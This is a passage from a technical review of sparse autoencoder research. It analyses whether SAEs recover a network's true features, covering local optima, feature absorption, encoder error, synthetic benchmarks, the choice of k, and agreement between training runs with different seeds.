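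In the main benchmark, anchoring 100 randomly chosen features raised TopK recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% of the 1,000 features. Without anchors, the SAE would have missed about 15 of those 100, so supplying their directions could account for 1.5 of the 2.7 percentage points. The remaining 1.2 points suggest a modest benefit for features that were not anchored.

For ReLU SAEs with 800 features, Tang and colleagues also report 100% recovery with anchoring but an average best match of only 0.436. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the average would be at least 0.9 if every feature had passed their usual threshold of 0.9 or 0.95.

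On real data, anchoring requires knowing some of the directions already. For CLIP image embeddings, the researchers used the average embeddings of 30 ImageNet classes as anchors, and the share of class averages with a close match among the latents rose from 0% to 24%. Similar classes have similar averages, and one latent can count as the match for several classes, so the anchors themselves may account for more than 30 matches. Class averages also may not be features the network uses.

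### Local optima

Training can also stop at a poor solution when a better one exists. Tang and colleagues give an example with the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. One latent has encoder weights $(1,1)$ and decoder vector $(1/2,1/2)$, and the other is dead. Both features are reconstructed as $(1/2,1/2)$, for a total loss of 1. Changing only the decoder does not reduce the loss, and neither does a small change to only the encoder.

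This is a partial minimum, and the theorem shows that one exists for every achievable pattern in which each feature activates a single latent and at least one latent is activated by several features. Tang and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can get trapped at any of these partial minima. But the proof only shows that changing either matrix alone cannot lower the loss, which is also true at many saddle points, where changing both together does lower it.

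Even in their example, the loss can fall to zero without first rising. Rotating the active latent's encoder and decoder vectors together towards $(1,0)$ keeps the loss at 1. As the latent's response to the feature $(0,1)$ approaches zero, the dead latent can take over that feature if it has even a small weight on it, and the loss can then fall to zero. But gradient descent has no slope to follow during the rotation, and the dead latent receives no gradient until it becomes active.

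Resampling avoids the problem by resetting dead latents to point towards poorly reconstructed inputs. On an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, resampling led to a lower final loss than standard training over 30,000 steps. Standard training had therefore not reached the best solution, but a lower loss does not by itself mean that different runs would learn more similar dictionaries.

### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both persist

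When one feature is a special case of another, the true dictionary may not be a local optimum. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every local optimum must satisfy in classical dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, where the codes can take any non-negative values and no encoder restricts them.

For two latents with coefficients $z_1$ and $z_2$, let $\bar z_2$ be the average of $z_2$ over all inputs. Dorrell's condition then becomes

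$$\min_{z_1=0}\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2}\;\le\;1-\langle d_1,d_2\rangle\;\le\;\max_{z_1=0}\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2},$$

where the minimum and maximum cover the inputs on which latent 1 is inactive. The same must hold with the latents exchanged. The general version places the cosines between one latent and all the others inside the convex hull of the codes that occur while that latent is inactive.

Let latent 1 stand for "dog" and latent 2 for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, so is "labrador", and both ends of the inequality are zero. The cosine between the two vectors must then be 1, so two distinct vectors cannot form a local optimum.

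Suppose 20% of inputs mention a dog, including the 5% of all inputs that mention a labrador. Labradors produce the activation $p+q$ and other dogs produce $p$, where $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The true dictionary, $p$ and $q$, reconstructs every activation, and its codes have an average L1 norm of $0.20+0.05=0.25$.

Now tilt the labrador vector towards $p$, so that it becomes $(q+tp)/\sqrt{1+t^2}$. Reconstruction stays exact if, on labrador inputs, its coefficient rises to $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ and the dog coefficient falls to $1-t$. The L1 cost of a labrador input is then

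$$1-t+\sqrt{1+t^2},$$

which starts falling immediately, from 2 at $t=0$ to 1.41 at $t=1$. It can go no further, because the dog coefficient has reached zero. The average cost is now 0.22, and the "dog" latent is active on every dog except labradors.

This is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described in *A is for Absorption*. For example, in one SAE for the language model Gemma, a latent for words starting with S was inactive on the word "short". A blog post titled *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* gives essentially the same derivation but lets the labrador vector grow longer, which lowers the penalty on the child's inputs from 2 to 1. Fixing the length reduces the advantage of absorption but doesn't prevent it.

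Feature splitting also satisfies the condition. If every breed has its own latent, no general "dog" latent is needed, and no breed is nested inside another. Dorrell regards absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the other breeds". Tang and colleagues prove a weaker result about absorption. They show that an encoder can produce the absorbed pattern, but not that the pattern lowers the loss.

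If the dictionary is too small to include a separate labrador latent, the "dog" latent shifts toward the labrador direction. Without a bias or penalty, the best single vector for the dog inputs above is proportional to $p+0.30q$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true dog direction.

Absorption can occur even when the optimum is unique. Every run could learn the same absorbed dictionary without recovering the network's features. Ties can also make the optimum ambiguous. If three breeds are equally common and only one can have its own latent, there are three equally good dictionaries.

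### What the optimality conditions show about real SAEs

Dorrell tested the condition on an existing L1-trained SAE for a middle layer of GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, he found no violations in about 14 million pairs, or in sampled groups of up to 100 latents. He found violations when he applied the same SAE to other layers, to French and German Wikipedia, and to code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

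However, the pairwise condition is easy to satisfy. If a latent is active on 1% of inputs, its average value when active is 100 times its overall average. One typical activation when the other latent is inactive raises the upper end of the inequality to about 100, while the middle term never exceeds 2. A single labrador input on which "dog" is inactive could therefore be enough. Satisfying the condition rules out strict nesting but not nesting with rare exceptions. It also can't confirm an optimum, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

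The theory also doesn't directly cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Absorption can still help a TopK SAE, because representing a labrador with one latent instead of two leaves another of the k active latents free to reduce the remaining error.

A large enough dictionary removes bad local optima, but the required size is impractical. For $N$ activations, Dorrell shows that the problem has an equivalent convex form once there are $N(N+1)/2$ latents, so every local optimum of that form is global. For 512 million activations, this would take $1.3\times10^{17}$ latents. The best solution at that width can use one latent for each ray of data extending from the bias vector, which makes the dictionary closer to a list of the training data than to a set of reusable features. This happens because, if an activation uses two latents, replacing them with a single latent pointing from the bias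 vector to that activation gives the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty.

### The encoder gap

Dorrell's analysis assumes the best possible codes, but an SAE produces its codes in one pass, which can introduce errors even when the dictionary is correct and the activations are exact sparse sums. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk by Fumero (2026), gives upper and lower bounds on this error. The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and the number of active latents, and the lower bound depends on how much the code changes when it is decoded and encoded again.

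Suppose a dictionary consists of two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6, and a ReLU encoder uses them as its weights. If the true code is $(1,1)$, each latent also picks up 0.6 from the other, so the encoder returns $(1.6,1.6)$. In general, the error of such an encoder in an active latent is at most $(k-1)\mu$ times the largest coefficient, where $k$ is the number of active latents and $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between distinct dictionary vectors. In this example the bound is 0.6, which equals the actual error.

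Decoding $(1.6,1.6)$ and encoding the result gives $(2.56,2.56)$. This further change reveals the original error without any knowledge of the true code. If the combined operation of decoding and encoding never magnifies a difference between codes by more than a factor $L$, then

$$\|\hat z-z\|\;\ge\;\frac{\|E(D\hat z)-\hat z\|}{L},$$

where $z$ is the true code and $\hat z=E(Dz)$ is the encoder's output. The numerator compares the same operation applied to $\hat z$ and to $z$, so it can be at most $L\|\hat z-z\|$. Here $L=1.6$, and the bound is an error of $0.96/1.6=0.6$ in each latent, which is again exact.

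The researchers penalized this instability during training, which improved the recovery of codes in their experiments. But a stable code can still be wrong. In the four-vector example at the start of this section, the encoder that uses only $d_1$ and $d_2$ returns exactly the same code when it is applied again to the decoded vector, even if the network had combined $d_3$ and $d_4$.

Nelson and colleagues measured how much the encoder contributes to disagreement between runs. They replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the coefficients each time it selects a latent. They also trained SAEs with a five-step encoder, where each step can correct the previous code for interactions between latents. To compare two runs, they matched the latents and divided the number active in both runs by the number active in either. The table shows this ratio as an approximate number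 of shared latents out of 40.

| Data and SAE | SAE's own encoder | Matching pursuit solver |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, signed codes | 26 | 38 |
| Synthetic, penalty on overlap, five-step encoder | 40 | 40 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 23 | 21 |
| Pythia-160M, signed codes | 31 | 23 |
| Pythia-160M, penalty on overlap | 28 | 26 |
| Pythia-160M, penalty on overlap, five-step encoder | 22 | 20 |

The synthetic data in the table come from a dictionary of independent random vectors. On these data, the one-pass encoder clearly caused most of the disagreement, since a better solver or a better encoder removed most of it. On Pythia-160M, the solver reduced agreement in every case. The five-step encoder reduced the average squared reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement also fell, from about 28 latents to 22.

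A weak encoder therefore can't be the main cause of the disagreement on real activations. However, matching pursuit is an imperfect reference because it chooses latents greedily. When several latents fit almost equally well, a small difference between two dictionaries can change which ones it selects.

### Telling the causes apart

Runs may differ because the best solution is not unique, because training reaches different local optima, or because the encoder misses the best codes. These causes can occur together, but each should produce different experimental results.

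| Cause | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encoder | Freeze one dictionary and search for better codes | One code is clearly best, and the encoder misses it |
| Non-unique codes | Freeze one dictionary and search for better codes | Different sets of latents give almost the same error |
| Local optima | Compare many runs by their final loss | Runs with lower loss agree more, and restarts improve the worse runs |
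| Non-unique dictionary | Compare the best solutions from many runs | The dictionaries differ even when each reaches the lowest possible loss |

Freezing the dictionary isolates differences between codes. Nelson and colleagues instead ran the solver on each run's own dictionary, so their comparison mixes these with differences between dictionaries. The search must also look for several good codes, because a deterministic solver always returns the same one.

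Distinguishing local optima from a non-unique dictionary is harder, because two runs with equal loss might both be stuck at poor solutions. For the L1 problem, Dorrell shows that if a solution is locally optimal and no residual is longer than half the weight of the L1 penalty, then no dictionary of any size can do better. If two different dictionaries both meet this condition, the optimum is not unique. Failing the condition proves little, because a dictionary can be the best of its size even when a larger one would do better.

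Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation causes most of the remaining disagreement between runs on real activations. The five-step encoder's results are consistent with that, but average agreement can't distinguish local optima from ties. To tell them apart, researchers would need to check whether agreement rises as the loss approaches its minimum.

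## Synthetic data with known features

In tests on synthetic data, researchers choose the feature directions, generate activations as sparse sums of them, and compare the directions the SAE learns with the ones they chose. These tests show whether a training method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether language models satisfy those assumptions, because the researchers build them into the data.

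### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

Song and colleagues ran the smallest of these tests. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and made 50,000 activations, each a sum of three randomly chosen directions with Gaussian coefficients. They then trained SAEs with 16 latents from five random starting points and measured the matched cosine similarity with the true dictionary. TopK SAEs with $k=3$ scored 0.97, and standard SAEs, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, scored 0.63.

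Random vectors also score well in so few dimensions. The best of 16 random vectors has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with any given direction. The score requires a one-to-one pairing, which lowers the average to roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE did hardly better than a random dictionary.

This is one of the few experiments that satisfy the classical conditions. Three-term codes in such a dictionary are unique. The 50,000 activations cover every group of three features and far exceed the 2,240 that the theorem for random coefficients requires. So the true dictionary is the only one of its size that reproduces the data with three-term codes, but the standard SAE did not find it.

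Part of the failure may come from the coefficients' signs. Gaussian coefficients are negative half the time, but a ReLU code has no negative entries, so a ReLU SAE would need 32 latents to represent 16 features in both directions. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof selects by absolute value and keeps the sign. If the experiment used the same encoder, TopK had an advantage unrelated to how it enforces sparsity.

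### Too many latents or too few

Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so the dictionary will usually be the wrong size. With 160 latents for 80 features and $k=8$, the match with the true dictionary was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77.

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to selection ambiguity: several latents can match one feature well, and different runs settle on different ones. For example, with two perpendicular features and four latents, one run might learn three copies of the first feature and one of the second, while another run learns the reverse. Both dictionaries contain both features, so both match the truth perfectly. But only two of the four latents in one run can be paired with identical latents in the other, so the agreement between the runs is 0.5.

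The two scores also cover different latents. The match with the true features counts only the best 80 latents, one for each feature, while the agreement between runs counts all 160. If the best 80 averaged 0.95 agreement between runs, the other 80 would have to average 0.59 to give 0.77 overall. Large dictionaries can therefore agree poorly between runs even if every run found every feature. But without the true features to compare against, a researcher cannot tell which 80 latents to keep.

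With 80 latents for 800 features, the match with the truth fell to 0.75 and agreement fell to 0.60. An appendix experiment of the same size, in 20 dimensions, gave 0.74 and 0.62. In that many dimensions, a random vector has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 features, and two random dictionaries of 80 vectors have an agreement of about 0.52. The SAEs in the appendix experiment exceeded these chance levels by only about 0.07 and 0.10, so they learned something, but much less than one would infer from the raw scores alone.

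The same appendix shows that agreement between runs can rise without better recovery of the true features. The researchers divided the 800 features into clusters and drew all of each activation's active features from one cluster. As the number of clusters rose from 1 to 100, agreement between runs rose from 0.621 to 0.665, while the match with the true features stayed at about 0.74.

### Common and rare features

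A few words are very common and most are rare, roughly following Zipf's law, and features may be distributed the same way. To imitate this, Song and colleagues used ten clusters of 80 features and made the $i$-th cluster's probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$. In an SAE with 80 latents, the number matched to each cluster was roughly proportional to $p_i^{1.34}$, so the common clusters got more latents than their frequency alone would suggest. By that formula, the most common cluster supplies 34% of the activations and gets about 36 of the 80 latents, while the rarest supplies 3.4% and gets about two.

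Recovery was better for the common clusters. Song and colleagues' explanation is that common clusters can get at least as many latents as they have features, while rare ones get too few. But the common clusters can't have had that many in this experiment, because the whole SAE had only as many latents as a single cluster had features. Even the most common cluster had fewer than half as many latents as features.

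A larger version has 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters, with a long tail of very rare features. Frequently active latents were more reproducible between runs, especially in dictionaries of 1,000 or 10,000 latents. But each cluster has eight features and each activation contains eight, so the features of a cluster are always active together. With Gaussian coefficients, infinitely many other sets of eight directions would generate the same data. No method could recover the individual features from this data, so the experiment can only test how frequency relates to agreement between runs.

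### A sparse autoencoder designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues worked at sizes closer to those of real SAEs, with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions and 40 active at a time. They used two datasets, one with independent random vectors as feature directions and one with directions drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, which form clusters. They changed the TopK SAE in three steps, each addressing one obstacle to identifiability.

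First, they allowed signed codes, so the encoder keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. Second, they added the penalty on the overlap measure $R$ described earlier, with a weight of 0.1.

Third, they replaced the one-pass encoder with one that takes five steps:

$$z^{(i)}=\mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\!\left(Sz^{(i-1)}+W(x-b)\right),\qquad z^{(0)}=0.$$

AbsTopK is the signed selection from the first change, and $S$ is a learned matrix that corrects each latent using the others' values. In the earlier example of two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6, the one-pass encoder returned 1.6 for each latent instead of 1. If $S$ subtracts 0.6 times the other latent's previous value from 1.6 at each step, the successive estimates are 1.6, 0.64, 1.22, 0.87 and 1.08, which approach 1.

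The table gives the average squared reconstruction error and the matched cosine similarity between runs.

| SAE | Error, independent | Agreement, independent | Error, clustered | Agreement, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.357 | 0.633 |
| Signed codes | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.303 | 0.804 |
| Signed codes, penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.319 | 0.843 |
| Signed codes, penalty, five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.040 | 0.932 |

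Two random dictionaries of this size would agree at only about 0.12, so chance agreement is not a concern. But these scores compare runs with each other, and Nelson and colleagues do not report how well any run matches the true dictionary. On independent features, the final SAE very probably did recover the true dictionary. Its error is almost zero, and it is hard to see how a different dictionary could reproduce data made of exact 40-term sums in constantly varying combinations.

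Most of the improvement on independent features came from allowing signed activations. The true coefficients are signed, so a TopK SAE would need 8,192 latents to cover both directions of every feature, but it has only 4,096. The score treats opposite vectors as equal, so if each run perfectly learned a random half of the 8,192 directions, about 62% of the latents would have an exact partner in the other run, and the overall agreement would be about 0.67. The observed 0.606 is not far below that. Plain TopK was the wrong model for these data, so its low score is weak evidence of how it would do on features whose coefficients are always positive.

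The penalty made no difference on independent features, whose directions are already about as spread out as random vectors. On clustered features it raised agreement from 0.804 to 0.843 and lowered $R$ from 0.229 to 0.095, slightly below the 0.103 expected for random vectors. But the true directions are clustered, so a dictionary that had learned them should have more overlap than a random one. The five-step SAE had an $R$ of 0.230 despite the penalty, and its runs agreed best. This suggests that the penalty had pulled the one-pass SAE's dictionary away from the true directions. The comparison doesn't include a five-step SAE without the penalty, so the penalty may not have contributed to the final result.

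### What the matching pursuit comparison isolates

Nelson and colleagues' matching pursuit comparison separates faults in the dictionaries from faults in the encoders. If two runs' codes agree more when matching pursuit replaces the encoders, the dictionaries could support better codes than the encoders produced.

On independent features, the solver raised the overlap between two plain TopK runs from about 8 shared latents out of 40 to only 12, so the dictionaries themselves were poor. With signed codes, the solver raised the overlap from 26 to 38. On clustered features, it raised the signed SAE's overlap from about 23 to 32. The five-step encoder reached 37 without the solver, and adding the solver did not increase the overlap.

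A rough calculation shows why one encoder pass is not enough here, even with the true dictionary. Suppose the encoder's weights are the true feature directions and the 40 active features have strengths of about 1. Interference from the other active features adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.23 to each readout. Among more than 4,000 inactive latents, a few will get readouts above 0.7 by chance and displace weak active ones. About six of the 40 chosen latents would be wrong, and the squared error would be around a quarter of the activation's squared length, not much below the 0.318 that the signed SAEs reached.

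These data also make encoding easier because the active features have similar strengths. Nelson and colleagues generate a code by drawing 4,096 Gaussian numbers and keeping the 40 largest in absolute value, so all 40 are strong, and the weakest is typically about 70% as large as the strongest. Real features may well have a wider range of strengths, which would make the weak ones much harder to tell from interference.

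The final SAE's success also shows that the matching theorem is much stricter than necessary. The runs agreed almost perfectly even though their average squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03, well above the theorem's best-case limit of 0.007.

### Features that occur together

In the tests above with randomly chosen features, any two features occur together only by chance. Chen and colleagues varied how often features occur together. They used 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three active per input, and trained an SAE with 2,048 latents by bias adaptation. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.946 with it. This threshold is demanding, since the best of 2,048 random vectors would reach only about 0.49.

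Their theory predicts that recovery will get worse as the co-occurrence measure $\rho$ approaches $1/\sqrt F$, which is 0.0625 for 256 features. Recovery did drop sharply near this value. The histogram of each latent's best match with a feature had a clear peak close to 1 when $\rho$ was below the threshold, but that peak disappeared once $\rho$ reached it.

The collapse occurred at a co-occurrence of only 6%. If the three features are chosen at random, a given feature appears in 0.8% of the inputs that contain another, so 6% is about eight times the chance rate. Related features, like the earlier "cat" and "animal", would co-occur far more often than 6%.

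However, the experiment used only one number of features. It shows a collapse near 0.06, but doesn't test the formula's prediction that the threshold would fall to 0.016 for 4,096 features. The threshold also doesn't apply to every SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, and gave one of them a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. That feature is then present on 64% of the inputs that have any given other feature, well above the formula's threshold of $1/\sqrt5=0.45$. An SAE with the right $k$ still recovered all five. Perpendicular features are an easy case, and the theory concerns large numbers of features, but the result shows that co-occurrence alone doesn't make recovery impossible.

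Chen and colleagues also tested 384 features, half of them "strong" and half "weak". When the weak features were less than 0.3 times as common as the strong ones, recovery dropped significantly under bias adaptation with a single target density. Bias adaptation with several groups of latents, each with its own target, still found a substantial fraction of the weak features even when they were less than a tenth as common. When the weak features had smaller coefficients instead, using groups gave no clear advantage.

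### When k is wrong

The classical theorems assume $k$ is known, but SAE users have to guess it. They usually treat the choice as a trade-off between easier interpretation with fewer active latents and better reconstruction with more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that $k$ has a correct value and that an SAE with any other value learns the wrong features.

In the five-feature test, two features are active on average, and a BatchTopK SAE with $k=2$ learned all five exactly. The researchers then set $k$ to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because its $k$ is an average. The SAE moved away from the correct dictionary even when training started there. When one feature was correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each took on a component of it, with the same sign as the correlation, but they did not mix when there was no correlation.

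This happens because the true dictionary no longer gives the lowest error. Suppose only one latent may be active and the features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. 40% of inputs contain just the first feature, 40% contain both, and the rest contain neither. With the true dictionary, the reconstruction omits one feature from every input that contains both, so the average squared error is 0.4. Replacing the second vector with $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ reduces the error to zero.

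Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum. Let $P_1$ be the probability that the first feature occurs alone and $P_{12}$ the probability that both occur. If the first latent represents the joint inputs, tilting it by a small angle $\theta$ towards the second feature changes the expected error by about

$$P_1\theta^2-2P_{12}\theta,$$

which is negative for small enough $\theta$ whenever the features ever occur together. By this argument even independent features should mix, but in the experiment they did not. The likely explanation is that the proof has no bias terms and allows one latent per input. BatchTopK drops the weakest activations across a whole batch, so what it leaves out of independent features is unrelated to the other features present, and the decoder bias can absorb the average.

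A larger test used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At $k=5$ every latent was a mixture of features, and at $k=18$ many latents were still correct. With both limited to $k=5$, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Comparing reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore have favored the SAE with the wrong features.

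The starting value of $k$ also mattered. The SAE recovered the features when $k$ fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when $k$ rose from 2 to 11 on the same data. This is fairly direct evidence that training can get stuck in a local optimum when a much better solution exists.

Song and colleagues likewise found that recovery peaked at the true value, $k=8$, and fell faster below it than above. The peak is hard to interpret, however, because their test had 40 features in 8 dimensions. Any eight vectors in general position span an 8-dimensional space, so almost any dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly with eight-term codes. Exact reconstruction at that sparsity therefore doesn't distinguish the true dictionary from almost any other, and two random dictionaries of this size would already agree at about 0.7.

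The Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic benchmark by Tang and colleagues, supports the idea that too large a $k$ does less harm than one that is too small. The TopK SAE that recovered every feature in the benchmark had a $k$ about three times the average number of active features. The benchmark is an easy test in other ways, because its features are independent and it has only 1.3 times as many features as dimensions.

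### Finding the right k without knowing the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between all pairs of dictionary vectors to find the right $k$ when the features are unknown. If latents mix in parts of the same features, their vectors should become more alike. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true value of 11 over five training runs. JumpReLU SAEs gave broadly the same result, and they settled near 11 by themselves over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

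This is almost inevitable when the features are perpendicular, because the true dictionary then has an average cosine of zero and any mixing can only raise it. When the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap, the average cosine was still lowest at roughly the true $k$. With only 25 latents, it was lowest at 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. None of these tests has clusters of similar features, and in the clustered data of Nelson and colleagues, the SAE whose runs agreed best was not the one with the least overlap. If a language model's features are clustered, the average cosine may be lowest at the wrong $k$.

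For the test on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B over a range of $k$. At low $k$ the average cosine rose steeply in both models, with a bend in the curve near $k=200$. They also measured how well a few latents could predict labelled concepts in more than 100 tasks, and performance peaked at about the same $k$. The agreement between these two different measures is the best evidence that something changes near $k=200$.

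The exact value is less certain. For layer 5 of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a long range, and its lowest point was not at the bend. At layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At $k=750$, the projections of inputs onto the dictionary vectors suggested that $k$ was too high for some latents and too low for others. The researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also found that values below 100 are very common among public SAEs, even for large models.

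If they are right, most of the SAEs in this literature have mixed latents. As with absorption, every run could learn the same mixtures, so the runs would not necessarily disagree. A larger $k$ also takes SAEs further from the coherence guarantee. For 32,768 latents on Gemma-2 2B, that guarantee ends at $k=25$ even for the best possible dictionary, which is an eighth of the value these tests indicate.

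### New combinations of features

An SAE that has learned the true features can still encode them incorrectly when they occur in a combination it didn't see in training. Take two features whose directions have a cosine of −0.6, and suppose they never occur together in the training data. A ReLU encoder that uses the two directions as its weights encodes each feature correctly when it occurs alone, because the other latent's readout is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. If both features then appear at strength 1, each readout is $1-0.6=0.4$, so the code is $(0.4, 0.4)$ instead of $(1,1)$, even though the dictionary is correct. A search for the best code in the same dictionary would return $(1,1)$.

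This is the encoder gap again, but training can't close it because the mistake doesn't increase the training loss. In the opposite case, the problem is in the dictionary itself. If two features always occur together in training, as in the example at the start, and share a single latent, that latent will be wrong when one of them later appears alone.

The synthetic tests with randomly chosen features hardly address this problem. Song and colleagues' smallest dataset contains every possible group of three features many times over. In the data of Nelson and colleagues, almost every input is a new combination of 40 features, but any given pair occurs together about 7,600 times over 82 million training samples, so the encoder has many examples from which to learn to separate the two. Features in text probably don't co-occur so evenly. A more realistic test would exclude inputs that contain certain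 pairs of features from training, then present those pairs together and score the dictionary and the codes separately.

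## Retraining on real activations with different random seeds

Real activations have no true dictionary to compare with, so researchers can instead retrain an SAE with a different random seed and check whether it learns the same dictionary. Results on the small model Pythia-160M look contradictory. Paulo and Belrose found that fewer than half of the latents recur in a second run, while Song and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.80.

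### How to compare two runs

The order of latents is arbitrary in each run, so comparing two dictionaries starts with matching their latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, and matching 65,536 latents takes a few hours. A faster method matches each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a match.

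One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching give different results when dictionaries contain duplicates. In the earlier example of two runs that duplicate different features, one-to-one similarity is 0.5, but nearest-neighbour similarity is 1. On real activations, the two methods give nearly the same results. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of recurring latents from both, and in the GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. Different numbers of duplicates therefore can't be the main reason SAEs trained on real activations differ across seeds.

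One can then average the similarities to get the matched cosine similarity, or count the latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. Chance matches are far below that. Among 16,384 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best match for any given direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.15. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same, because it allows an angle of 46 degrees. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it counts as a match for either one.

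The chance level is also higher if the vectors share an offset. Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) grouped Pythia-160M activations into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres. After they subtracted the mean activation, the average fell to almost zero. A dictionary whose vectors stay close to the data mean can therefore score well without learning much.

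Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, changed the initial weights between runs but kept the training batches in the same order. Fully independent runs, which would also vary the batch order, might agree somewhat less.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of text. They paired the latents from two runs with different seeds, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary vectors. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same counterpart and both cosines were above 0.7. By this test, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the share was only 30%. A blog post by EleutherAI, their research group, gives about 53% for TopK SAEs, so the share depends on the setup.

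The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so the result depends less on the exact threshold than it would if most pairs were near 0.7.

Adding runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight, so latents must differ greatly in how reliably they recur. For example, the 42% and 35% figures would both fit a dictionary in which 37% of latents recur every time and the rest have a 7% chance each time. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar split with 96 runs on GPT-2. The trend over nine runs also suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many runs were added, but this is an extrapolation.

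Paulo and Belrose also found that wider dictionaries and larger values of $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

They argue that feature absorption isn't the main cause of disagreement between runs, because smaller $k$ and longer training make absorption worse, yet they made runs agree more. The argument is reasonable, although high agreement would not rule out absorption that every run shares.

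Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use the explanation to predict which texts would activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the average latent scored 0.72. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. Its best match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to single characters or fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

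A convincing explanation of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent will recur. The explanation may describe a real pattern in the text that an SAE trained with another seed divides up differently.

### Average similarity and activation density

Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens. TopK with $k=20$ had the highest matched cosine similarity, 0.82 over three runs. On the larger Gemma-2 2B, with 65,536 latents and $k=80$, TopK reached 0.79.

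Latents that are active more often agree better:

| Tokens per million on which the latent is active | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Lack of data could explain the low similarity of the rarest latents. At these densities, they would have been active only about 50 to 1,200 times in 500 million tokens. But there are few of them, so recovering them better would remove only a minority of the disagreement. The two rarest bands together account for about 26% of the total shortfall from perfect agreement, while the middle band, from 54 to 1,200 tokens per million, accounts for about 59%.

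Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship between how often a latent was active and whether it recurred across runs. The most active latents usually recurred in every run and the least active usually recurred in no other run, but a significant number of unshared latents were active more often than latents that recurred in every run.

Song and colleagues also checked whether similar vectors come with similar explanations. They had a language model rate how alike the explanations of paired latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

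### Why 30% and 0.80 are compatible

The average cosine similarity and the share of latents above 0.7 measure different things. A pair with a cosine of 0.65 contributes 0.65 to the average but isn't counted in the share. The published figures allow a rough conversion between the two.

Of the 16,383 pairs that Song and colleagues sorted by similarity, 83% had a cosine above 0.58. The average over all pairs was 0.82, so between 54% and 83% of them must have been above 0.7. Fewer pairs would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoder weights to match.

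Paulo and Belrose report an average similarity of 0.72 for latents whose two pairings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. At least 42% of latents are in the first group, so the overall average for their Pythia-160M SAE is between 0.49 and 0.72. That is well above what "42% shared" might suggest but still below 0.82, so the choice of metric explains only part of the gap.

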